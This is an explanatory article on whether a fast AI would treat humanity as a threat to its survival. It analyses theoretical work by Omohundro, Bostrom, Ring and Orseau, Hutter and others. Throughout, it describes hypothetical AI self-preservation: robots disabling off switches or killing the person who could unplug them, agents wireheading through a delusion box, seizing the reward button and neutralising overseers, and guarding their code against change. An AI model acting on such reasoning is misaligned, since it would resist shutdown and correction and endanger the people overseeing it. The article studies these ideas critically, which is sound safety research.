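# Would an AI running on very fast external hardware see humanity as a threat to its survival?

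## What does the question ask, and what would make the answer yes?

Since the late 2000s, AI safety researchers have asked whether a capable AI system would protect itself from the people who built it. One version of the question concerns a program that knows it is a program, runs on machines that belong to someone else, and thinks far faster than the people who can switch it off. If it thinks at a thousand times human speed, the minute an operator needs to reach the power switch gives it almost seventeen hours of thinking. The question is whether such a program would see humanity as a threat to its survival.

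The question grew out of two lines of work. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful goal-directed system, even a chess-playing robot, would resist being turned off. In 2011, Ring and Orseau treated this concern mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and a companion paper by studying agents whose own code can change.

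### Agents, goals and self-models

An agent is a system that chooses its actions based on what it expects them to cause. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, moves a bishop because it predicts that the move will help it win. An agent's environment is everything it acts on and observes. For the robot, that includes the board and the opponent, but also the wall socket and the roboticist who built it.

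A utility function is a rule that gives each possible course of events a number for how much the agent values it. If the chess robot's rule counts games won, a year with 900 wins scores 900, and a year with three wins followed by storage in a cupboard scores 3. Ring and Orseau call the rule *u*, and it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history of actions and observations. A second function, *w*, sets how much each future moment counts. Their agents weigh the possible futures by probability and pick the action with the highest expected total. The chess robot's rule does not include the roboticist's life or the robot's own continued existence.

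The robot's final goal, which it wants for its own sake, is to win games. Getting money for chess books is an instrumental goal, which it wants only because the books help it win. Survival can be either kind of goal. Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that people usually place some final value on staying alive. A designer could build an AI that places no final value on survival, but the AI would still have reason to keep running as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival.

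The last term is self-model, which means an agent's representation of its own program, machinery and likely behaviour. The chess robot's self-model could include only that its moves come from a program, that the program runs on a computer in the next room, and that the computer stops when someone pulls the plug. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* formalises the idea with AI systems that learn models of their own calculations of future value. For language models, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies itself as "Claude, made by Anthropic", or that can tell a test from real use.

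### Two meanings of "external hardware"

In the 2011 theory papers, external hardware is a mathematical convenience. The agent's code is stored as text in the environment, which in the harshest version can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there and sends back the resulting action. Nothing in the environment can damage that computer, and nobody can unplug it. The agent can still come to an end, because altered code may no longer pursue the original utility function. Ring and Orseau call this possibility mortality.

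Orseau and Ring first modelled their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. No real machine can compute AIXI exactly, and AIXI stands entirely outside its environment. Their agents were more realistic because their code was inside the environment, although a computer outside it still ran the code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed the outside computer too. Its agent is fully embedded, meaning that the environment computes it, can modify it, and limits its time and space.

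In practice, external hardware means machines in a data centre that a company owns and can switch off. Their operators also monitor what runs on them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models still in research in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and closely monitoring the models that OpenAI's staff use.

The answer depends a good deal on which kind of hardware the question means. A program on the theorists' computer has unlimited speed and is vulnerable only through its code, whereas a program in a data centre has limited speed and people can get at both its code and its machines. The popular form of the question tends to combine the unlimited speed of the first with the off switch of the second. These need separate arguments, because a proof that an agent would guard its code doesn't show what it would do about its power supply.

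### Four steps from an off switch to an attack

For the answer to be yes in the sense that people fear, four things have to be true:

1. The agent learns that something can stop it.
2. This gives it a reason to prevent the stopping.
3. It identifies people as a source of the danger.
4. Acting against those people serves its goals better than its alternatives do.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes how a chess robot could acquire a motive to kill. The robot can't win games without power, so a future in which it is unplugged has very low utility, and it acquires the instrumental goal of staying plugged in. This goal conflicts with the roboticists' usual reassurance to nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. If the robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a motive to stop her permanently, and a utility function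 that counts only chess games gives murder no negative weight.

A Scientific American article describes a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to keep itself running by disabling its off switch "or even exterminating anyone who might interfere with its mission". Killing people is a much bigger step than disabling the switch. Once the switch no longer works, much of the danger to the robot is gone, and killing people would be risky and take time.

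Small changes to the chess robot break the sequence at different points. An ordinary chess program never starts the sequence, because it searches only board positions, and these don't include being unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes this objection to Omohundro, arguing that a program's goals have meaning only inside the search space its designers defined, so extra computing power will never lead it to look for moves outside that space. The objection seems right for chess programs but is much weaker for a system that can read about its own servers and run commands on them, because its designers have put the servers inside its search space.

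The robot could know all about the plug, and know that the power will go off tomorrow, but still have no reason to prevent the shutdown if its whole task is one game tonight. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future, and this robot's goal ends before the power goes off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, grants another exception, a system whose goal is to turn itself off, though he considers such "perverse" goals irrelevant to most real systems.

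The robot could instead be in a town with a failing electricity grid. It still has good reason to keep running, because it has a year of chess ahead of it, but its records show forty blackouts and no case of a person unplugging it. The grid threatens its survival, while people restart it.

Even if a robot correctly expects that its roboticist may unplug it, attacking her may be a poor plan. Suppose it will win 1,000 games this year if it keeps running and none if she unplugs it. If it does nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that she will unplug it immediately, so it can expect 800 wins. If it explains that the noise worrying her is only a loose fan, that chance drops to 5 percent and it can expect 950 wins. An attack has a 60 percent chance of working and otherwise leaves the robot permanently without power, so it can expect 600 wins. The robot therefore does best by explaining the noise.

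That outcome does not depend on any regard for the roboticist, so it is fragile. If the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time, its value would be 990, and the same robot with the same goal would attack. Bostrom makes this point about an agent that wants only to calculate decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people, but only as long as cooperation yields more decimals. An agent's choice also depends on how many alternatives it has. Ring and Orseau mention hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as ways an agent might reach a safe state.

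Omohundro's robot has a reason to stop one person, the roboticist who could unplug it. To see people in general as a threat, it would also have to conclude, perhaps, that others would unplug it in her place or help her.

*AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives he describes, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weak claim. That is enough to justify precautions, but a forecast needs each of the four steps to be very likely, and the uncertainty compounds across them. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 41 percent.

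### Threat belief, hostility and indifference

The question asks only whether the AI would hold a threat belief, which is a judgement that people may stop, alter or replace it. For an AI running in a data centre, that judgement is correct, but it becomes a motive only if the AI has a reason to prevent what it foresees. Even then, the AI might protect itself without hurting anyone, for instance by copying itself to another computer.

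Hostility means acting on a threat belief to harm or disable people. Omohundro's robot is hostile when it permanently stops the roboticist. The robot that talks about the fan isn't hostile, though it has the same threat belief.

An AI could also harm people through indifference, without seeing them as a threat. An agent that wants more computing power might take electricity, land or money that people need, and it would have the same reason to do so even if nobody had ever considered switching it off. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro argued that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that a system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom mentions both motives in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

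These motives respond to different remedies. An agent that would attack only because people endanger it would lose its motive if it believed a promise to leave it running, or if people were unable to harm it. Neither would stop an agent that wants the land people live on. A "no" to the question would therefore be only limited reassurance. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) hold that catastrophe does not require a hostile machine. They count human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment among the possible routes, along with autonomous systems that have the wrong objectives.

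### Why the argument needs neither consciousness nor fear

None of the four steps requires the AI to feel fear, even though the words "threat" and "survival" suggest it. Each step is a prediction or a comparison, and the chess robot would reach the same result whether or not it felt anything. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" for a related reason. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people do it because the consequences of not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. A robot could guard its plug for the same kind of reason.

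Part of the confusion comes from the word "conscious", which people use for several different things. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separates real understanding, self-awareness and subjective experience. An agent needs some understanding and a self-model to get through the four steps. Subjective experience is a separate matter, and the page tentatively suggests that a machine could reason about itself very well without it, much as a submarine moves through water without swimming.

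VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and attributes existential risk to intelligence. He quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which someone analyses a program and predicts that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the code will also create a form of machine consciousness does not change that prediction.

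Consciousness could still affect the risk. VanRullen allows that a conscious AI might be safer because it felt empathy for people, or that very high intelligence might require consciousness, in which case the more dangerous systems would also be the conscious ones. An AI's belief that it is conscious might matter too, even if the belief were false. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) considers an AI that regards itself as a utility monster, a being whose well-being is so great that utilitarian ethics would put its interests above everyone else's. Such an AI might decide that killing all humans was morally correct even if it didn't see them as a threat.

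## Can an agent work out that it can be destroyed?

An agent can't guard against being stopped until it works out that something can stop it. This possibility is obvious to a person, but AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, seems unable to recognize it. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about how much that matters.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what sort of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could generate. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares it to an idealised chess computer that plays perfectly by thinking through all possible combinations of moves. AIXI does the same with all possible actions in each of those worlds.

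In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for choosing the action at step *k*:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be generating the world, and *U* is a general-purpose computer that runs it. For each imagined future, the last sum covers the programs that would produce both that future and everything AIXI has already seen. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 20-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 30-bit one. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from now until a final step *m*. The alternating "max" and "sum" signs describe the planning, in which AIXI takes the best available action at every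 future step, averaging over what the world might send back.

The assumption that AIXI survives is in those "max" signs, which have AIXI choose every action from now until step *m* with its reasoning intact. None of the programs can alter this, because they only produce observations and rewards. Even if one of them describes a world that contains AIXI's own computer, and AIXI predicts everything a camera pointed at that computer would show, AIXI can't represent the idea that the computer is choosing its actions. Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game, who still has the controller in his hands whatever happens on the screen.

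### The anvil problem

Suppose a close approximation of AIXI runs on a computer in a workshop and controls an arm that can release an anvil hanging above the computer. According to *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), if the agent has only ever seen the workshop, it will probably expect to go on seeing it after the anvil lands. If it has learned that its camera lens gets gritty, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is out of the way.

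A made-up example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and earns half a point at each, so it expects 50 points if it leaves the anvil alone. It thinks there is a 5 percent chance that dropping the anvil will double its reward at every later step, and a 95 percent chance that its reward will stay the same. It earns nothing on the step when it drops the anvil. Dropping the anvil is then worth about 52 points, so the agent drops it. The agent treats this as an experiment that risks only one step's reward, because it expects to survive.

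A little doubt would change the decision. If the agent moved 10 percentage points of probability from "life carries on as before" to "no reward ever again", the drop would be worth only about 47 points. The dispute is over whether AIXI could ever develop that doubt.

### Would knowing its own hardware help?

Bensinger writes his argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes a scanner that passes over the agent's transistors and reports the state of each one as a 0 or a 1. In time the agent would have an accurate model of its own hardware and how that hardware relates to its surroundings.

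Bensinger accepts that AIXI could have an accurate model but denies that this would help, because the scanner's reports are just more observations. AIXI could predict that the scanner will report wreckage after the anvil lands, and it would still plan its next move on the assumption that its memories were undamaged. It lacks what he calls a bridge hypothesis, a revisable belief about how the agent's own experiences and computations correspond to physical events, and has a fixed rule instead.

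Xia then suggests including programs that halt, so that AIXI can consider death as a possibility. AIXI's mathematics already partly allows for this. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets probability missing from AIXI's predictions as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Bensinger objects that a program which reproduces AIXI's whole experience and then stops needs an extra rule for stopping, so it will be longer, and carry less weight, than a program that carries on. He compares this to suffering strange injuries one morning while making toast. You might then expect another burn, but you would hardly expect the universe to end the next time you touched the toaster.

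This argument is weaker than the one about the scanner because it depends on the length of the extra rule. A four-bit rule would leave the stopping program with about 6 percent of the probability, which is enough to save the computer in the workshop. A 20-bit rule, perhaps needed to pick out anvils landing on one particular machine, would leave it with about one part in a million. Program length also depends on the choice of *U*, which AIXI's definition leaves open. Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The answer about the anvil therefore probably differs between versions of AIXI.

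People also learn about death by watching others die. Bensinger thinks AIXI can't do this, because it has no reason to class itself with the agents it observes. Its list contains only computable programs, and AIXI is not computable. AIXItl, a cut-down version that a large enough computer could run, considers only programs below a certain size and is itself larger than that. If AIXI saw an anvil crush an identical agent across the room, its own observations would continue, and it would treat the event as just another observation.

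### Learning from pain and small damage

Like AIXI, children don't start with a concept of death, and their parents keep them away from cliffs until they have one. Xia would similarly protect AIXI by lowering its reward a little whenever it reaches for something dangerous, and would let it experience harmless tampering, such as a magnet that slows one of its arms. AIXI is extremely good at extending patterns, so if eight dangerous objects each lowered its reward more as it got closer, it should predict that a ninth will too.

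Bensinger replies that this teaches AIXI what its trainers consider dangerous, which doesn't help with hazards they haven't thought of. AIXI might also notice that the punishment comes only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and try the cliff edge when nobody is there. He adds that, given enough time, AIXI would learn that the best way to get reward is to seize the button and neutralise anyone who tried to stop it. So an agent with no idea that it could die might still come into conflict with people, because they control something it wants.

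A commenter on Bensinger's post made perhaps the best case for AIXI, using the example of one agent running on several machines in different places, all sharing data. When one machine is destroyed, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act in that place. It can learn this without a special concept of death, and it could extend the pattern to the loss of every machine. In the same discussion, Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one.

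According to Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on the problem, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. His reason is that people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly managed fine. But people also feel pain, and those who can't often injure themselves badly. The comparison therefore supports training AIXI with something like pain, but is much weaker evidence that AIXI would be safe without it.

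The two eventually traced their disagreement to a technical detail of how AIXI treats past actions that it would not have chosen. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would never learn to avoid those rooms, because it plans its actions and doesn't try to predict them. It would keep going back in, intending to behave properly each time.

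Wyeth and Hutter's remedy, "hardened AIXI", recalculates at every step what it would have chosen at each earlier step. If it would have turned left but its camera shows that the robot turned right, the agent treats the mismatch as a fact about the world and can learn which rooms cause it. After engineers had harmlessly tampered with its computer a few times, the agent could infer that a falling anvil would permanently interfere with its actions, and it would avoid the anvil.

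Wyeth and Hutter's hardened AIXI treats the computer as something that has to work for its choices to have any effect. That seems to be enough for it to protect the machine, even though it never comes to believe that the computer does its thinking. But the agent has unlimited computing power, and a practical approximation might not draw the same conclusion.

### Agents that predict their own actions

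A more direct repair is to treat the agent's actions like the rest of its history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which looks for short programs that explain its whole history, including its own actions. But joint AIXI's choices, like AIXI's, are harder to compute than anything on its list of programs, so it can't represent the source of part of the history it is trying to learn. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, as if an adversary had picked the actions.

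In that case joint AIXI can fail at a very simple task, in which the environment copies each action back, so that pressing 1 returns 1 and pressing 0 returns 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some endless sequences of presses, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct answers shrinks towards zero. This happens when its predictions keep falling short of certainty. For example, an agent that gives the right answer a 90 percent chance fifty times in a row gives the whole run a chance of about half a percent. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure because the copying rule is on its list and keeps a fixed share of the weight.

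Wyeth and Hutter get their positive result by making a small change to joint AIXI. The probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, so they rescale these to add up to 1. The agent then learns to predict any deterministic environment on its list, whatever actions it has taken. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would ever produce the sequences that make it fail.

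Neither theorem shows that an agent can foresee its own destruction. The positive theorem covers only histories that go on forever, so it doesn't apply when an anvil cuts the history short. The rescaling that lets joint AIXI learn its environment also removes the missing probability, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death. Under their interpretation, the rescaled agent is certain that it will never die.

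Wyeth gets further by giving the programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the oracle, and answers at random where a definite reply would lead to a contradiction. The agent can then learn about its own behaviour, so even without any hardening it can discover that radiation makes it misbehave. But it may not trust itself. Wyeth's example is an agent that is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach the next island, but isn't certain it will choose to swim once in the water, so it may stay on the beach and never find out. Wyeth offered a proof that enough self-trust makes the agent's behaviour close to optimal, but has since marked the proof as broken.

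### What is still missing

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same material. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. That model would have to include all of Emmy, including the model in her head. She needs some way to learn about a world that contains her. Demski and Garrabrant call this naturalized induction and list it among the unsolved problems.

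Emmy doesn't need a complete self-model to avoid the anvil. A person can step out from under one without a map of her neurons, because she knows roughly that heavy objects crush heads and that she needs her head to think. But Demski and Garrabrant also list such rough models as an open problem, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how an agent should combine them with more detailed ones.

Too much self-knowledge causes a different problem. Suppose Emmy knows herself so well that she is certain she will step aside. To compare her options, she needs the probability that the anvil will crush her if she stays. The usual formula divides the probability that she stays and is crushed by the probability that she stays. Both are zero, so the result is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can choose a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and reasons by proof about its own code.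 If it searches for long enough, it takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would yield nothing. This is true only because the program never takes the ten, which makes any statement about what happens if it does trivially true.

People make such choices every day without getting stuck. These puzzles therefore show a gap in the theory of good reasoning and are poor evidence that a real machine couldn't know it could be destroyed.

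The most ambitious recent attempt to fill the gap is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). The agents it describes consider whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. This lets them reason from other agents to themselves, which Bensinger said AIXI could not do. A universe with two copies of the same 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, whereas two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours universes in which agents resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this preference always ties an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its surroundings.

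An agent like this can treat its twin's behaviour as evidence about its own. Meulemans and colleagues don't extend this to treating the twin's destruction as evidence that the agent can be destroyed too, though that would be a natural next step. They set aside the possibility that the agent or its environment might modify the rule the agent acts on, and they leave safe self-modification to future work. Orseau and Ring's model of a fully embedded agent does allow for such changes, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the most extreme version of the model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

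### Language models

AIXI has to learn everything from its own observations, which have never stopped. A language model starts with an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about data centres, power cuts, retraining and the retirement of older AI systems. It can learn from this text that systems like itself come to an end, much as people learn that they will die mostly from what others tell them.

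Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between language models and their agents, since both can predict a sequence that mixes their actions with the observations they receive, but the two learn very differently. The ideal agent weighs every hypothesis exactly, over a single uninterrupted lifetime. Training adjusts a language model's parameters on batches of separate texts, and the model then draws further conclusions from its current input. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem whether such training can produce the reliable foresight that their theory guarantees.

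The knowledge a model gets from training is also general and somewhat out of date, because most of the text is older than the model and describes its predecessors. The model has to get details of its own situation from later training or from the task at hand, and it has to connect them with itself. For example, it could know that companies retrain AI systems without knowing that engineers will replace the model on a particular server on Friday, or that it is that model. Bensinger's bridge hypotheses were meant to supply the same kind of connection.

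"Shutdown" can also mean several things for a language model. Switching off one server stops the work on that server, but copies elsewhere keep running. Retraining leaves a working model that may behave differently. Deleting every copy of the model's parameters ends it permanently. A model that outputs "I can be shut down" may not be able to distinguish these events, and a precaution against one could be useless against another. For instance, a second copy of the parameters protects against deletion but doesn't preserve a calculation interrupted by a power failure.

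A correct answer to "Can you be shut down?" is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model could produce that answer the same way it produces the capital of France or a line for a robot in a story. The same is true when a model correctly calls itself Claude.

A better test would give the model a job in which the fact matters, and never ask about it. Suppose a model running a ten-hour calculation reads in a log that its server will restart after six hours. If it saves its progress before then, it may have used the fact. The tester could then move the restart to the twelfth hour, or change the log entry so that it concerns a different server. Neither restart would threaten the calculation, so a model that understood its position would have no reason to make a special save. If the model made the same save in all three cases, it might only be copying what careful engineers do when they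 read the word "restart".

Models that work for hours on real machines probably have some practical knowledge of this kind, because models that ignore restarts tend to fail at their tasks and training favours success. A model that notices the test may behave differently, which makes the results harder to interpret. Even a clear pass wouldn't show the model's motive, since a helpful assistant that cared only about the calculation would also save its work before a restart.

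## What happens when an agent's code can be changed but its computer cannot?

In the harshest of the 2011 models, the environment can overwrite the agent's code but can't change the computer that runs it. Ring and Orseau had to change AIXI's formula to allow for this.

The computer is outside because no real machine could run an ideal agent like AIXI. The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), therefore splits the agent into a real part, the text of its program, and a fictional part, the computer.

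At each step the computer runs the code and produces an action with three parts: instructions for altering the agent's own inputs, an ordinary action such as moving an arm, and proposed code for the next step. The environment then returns an observation and the code that will run next, which may differ from what the agent proposed. Because the agent and environment take turns, infinite speed lets the agent plan perfectly but gives it no extra moves, just as a chess player with unlimited time still gets only one move per turn.

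The agent picks the action *a* with the highest value *v*, where

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',\,c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\bigr],\qquad h'=hao$$

Here *h* is the history so far, and *o* is a possible reply from the environment, made up of an observation *o″* and a code *c*. The agent weights each reply by its probability ρ. The square brackets contain the utility *u* of the extended history *h′*, multiplied by the weight *w* for that moment, and the value of everything afterwards.

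The last term makes the agent mortal. Ring and Orseau replace the "max" in AIXI's formula with *c*(*h′*), the action that the returned code would choose. Suppose that pulling a lever has a 10 percent chance of replacing the code with a program that never does anything. The mortal agent assumes it will do nothing in that case and scores the result with its original utility function, so it can work out that the lever is dangerous.

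### The delusion box

The first part of the agent's action programs a "delusion box", which stands for any means by which an agent can alter its own inputs. Everything the environment sends the agent passes through the box. The box initially changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it at every step. A real robot might do something similar by tampering with the hardware that issues its rewards.

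Ring and Orseau first asked how four immortal agents would use the box. The agents differ only in what gives them utility and which future steps they take into account.

| Agent | What earns it utility | Which future steps count | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally | Sets its reward to 1 |
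| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, which count once | All, but each step of delay halves the value | Feeds itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally | Feeds itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | One moment at a fixed distance ahead | Mostly leaves it alone |

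The reward-seeker is a reinforcement-learning agent, and AIXI is a special case of it. It has to decide whether to rely on a box that might not exist. If the box exists with probability *p*, using it is worth at least *p* per step. If the agent could earn an average reward of *r* honestly, leaving the box alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that earns half the maximum reward needs to be about 67 percent sure that the box exists, and one that earns 90 percent of it needs to be about 91 percent sure.

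The goal-seeker needs much less evidence that the box exists. Suppose its goal takes ten steps to reach honestly, but three faked observations would satisfy its test. The faked route is seven steps shorter, which makes it worth 128 times as much, so the agent will take it if the chance that the box exists is better than 1 in 128.

Each mistake lets the prediction-seeker rule out at least half the total weight of the worlds it still considers possible. Together, the worlds that contain a delusion box have more weight than the agent's actual world, so the agent needs fewer mistakes to learn that there is a box than to learn exactly how its world works. Once it knows about the box, it can stop making mistakes.

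The knowledge-seeker can't gain anything this way, because it already knows whatever it puts into its own inputs and learns nothing from seeing it again, as Orseau explained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proved that such an agent eventually explores its world optimally, for a certain class of horizons. But this version works only in worlds without chance. It can mistake noise for information, and Orseau said in the interview that it might stare at a detuned television forever. He was then finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on a version without this defect.

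The delusion box resembles a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. Hibbard (2013) says in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the analogy is exact only for the reward-seeker, because the other agents have no reward signal.

### How a reward-seeker comes to guard its code

An immortal agent risks nothing by using the box. To find out what a mortal one would do, Ring and Orseau defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. It has no other interests, but it has some reason to explore, because knowing about dangers helps it avoid them.

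The survival agent's caution can be permanent. Suppose pressing a certain button deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it will never press the button again, so it would not find out if the button later became harmless.

Ring and Orseau argue that the best possible reward-seeker behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent, given these special conditions:

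1. The agent's code can be only its original code or that of a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action, always keeps its own code, and makes the delusion box report a reward of 0.
2. The agent can fake its reward without losing any information about the world, including the reward it would really have received.
3. Both agents know exactly which world they are in, and both count the same future steps.

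The reward-seeker sets its reward to 1 whenever its code is intact, because anything less would not be optimal. The simpleton would have set the reward to 0, so a reward of 1 also means that the code is intact. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 at exactly those steps when its original code is running. Its total reward equals the number of steps it has survived, so any plan that is best for one agent is best for the other.

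A small example shows how much survival is worth to it. Suppose the reward-seeker has 100 steps left and has set its reward to 1. At the end of each step there is a 1 percent chance that something permanently replaces its code with the simpleton's. Its expected total is

$$1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots+0.99^{99}=\frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99}\approx 63$$

If the agent could remove the danger at the start, it would expect 100.

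An agent that had to work for its reward would need to weigh safety against work. If it earned nothing while removing the danger, and the 1 percent risk continued until it finished, the project would have to take 21 steps or fewer to be worthwhile. The reward-seeker doesn't face this trade-off, because the delusion box and its ordinary actions are separate parts of the same move. It can collect full reward at every step while using all its ordinary actions to protect its code. It has no other use for those actions, so it ends up as single-minded as the survival agent.

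The argument depends mostly on the first condition. The reward-seeker guards its code only because losing it means losing the reward. If the replacement code were a newer reward-seeker that also set the reward to 1, the old agent's formula would count those rewards in full, so it would have no reason to resist. The survival agent would still resist, because its own code would be gone.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because they don't have full proofs for all of them. For example, they define the survival agent using a check of its code at the end of each step, but their argument for equivalence puts the check at the beginning. This slip probably matters little over a long horizon. A bigger gap is that the argument covers only agents that already know their world. Ring and Orseau think it's reasonable to assume that a learning agent would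 eventually behave the same way, but they don't prove it.

The argument also doesn't involve people. The environment is a single program, and Ring and Orseau never say which part of it might overwrite the code. They mention humans only to compare the delusion box with drug use. The expected reward in the example would be 63 whether the 1 percent came from radiation, a failing disk or an engineer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument that does involve people: an agent that can tamper with its reward does best if it also makes sure that humans won't turn off its computer.

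### Agents that need more than survival

The goal-seeker's choice is more complicated because faking its observations blocks out the real ones, which it may need to notice a danger to its code. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue its goal honestly or to find somewhere safe and then use the box long enough to satisfy its test. They suggest it could make itself safe "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment".

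This is the closest their paper comes to an agent attacking something, but it only lists possibilities. They don't say which would work best, or give the environment interests that would make negotiation possible. The goal-seeker can also score only once, so it needs safety only until it satisfies its test. If three fake observations are enough, it needs three safe steps, whereas the reward-seeker wants to stay safe all the way to its horizon.

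The prediction-seeker has the same problem with blocked observations, and for it the problem persists. While it feeds itself an easy sequence, it makes no mistakes, but it also can't see what is about to happen to its code. If it looks at the real world, it makes wrong predictions and loses utility. Ring and Orseau again use a special case, in which the only possible replacement is a simpleton that lets all the real observations through and so makes many wrong predictions. In that case, the best prediction-seeker behaves much like a survival agent. A prediction-seeker that was still learning might instead keep blocking the real observations.

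The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to guard its code, because it has to keep choosing its actions intelligently to learn. But survival alone isn't enough for it. Ring and Orseau explain this with a simpler agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. If its replacement would receive only predictable observations, then every surprise requires the original code. But an agent with intact code can still go without surprises. Intact code is therefore necessary for this agent to score but not sufficient, whereas for the reward-seeker it was both.

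This affects the risks an agent will take. If it has learned everything about the room it is in, and going next door carries a 10 percent chance of losing its code, a survival agent will stay. A knowledge-seeker will go next door, because staying is worth nothing to it. Ring and Orseau say that mortality makes the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous" but that it otherwise behaves as designed. They conclude that it may be the best suited of the four agents for building a general AI.

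"As designed" only means that the agent doesn't cheat. Its utility function gives no weight to the people in the world it is exploring, and it might learn a great deal from experiments that hurt them. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from overwriting its code before it had finished exploring. So we can infer little about its safety from the result that it doesn't reduce to a survival agent.

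### The Simpleton Gambit

The companion paper, which opens Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks's conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), considers a gentler environment that can read the agent's code, which only the agent can change. The environment can still influence the code by offering the agent something in return for changing it.

Orseau and Ring call their example the Simpleton Gambit. A famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you as intelligent as a stone. The operation has a small chance of going wrong. The reward-seeker is offered a reward of 1 at every future step if it replaces itself with a program that always takes the same action.

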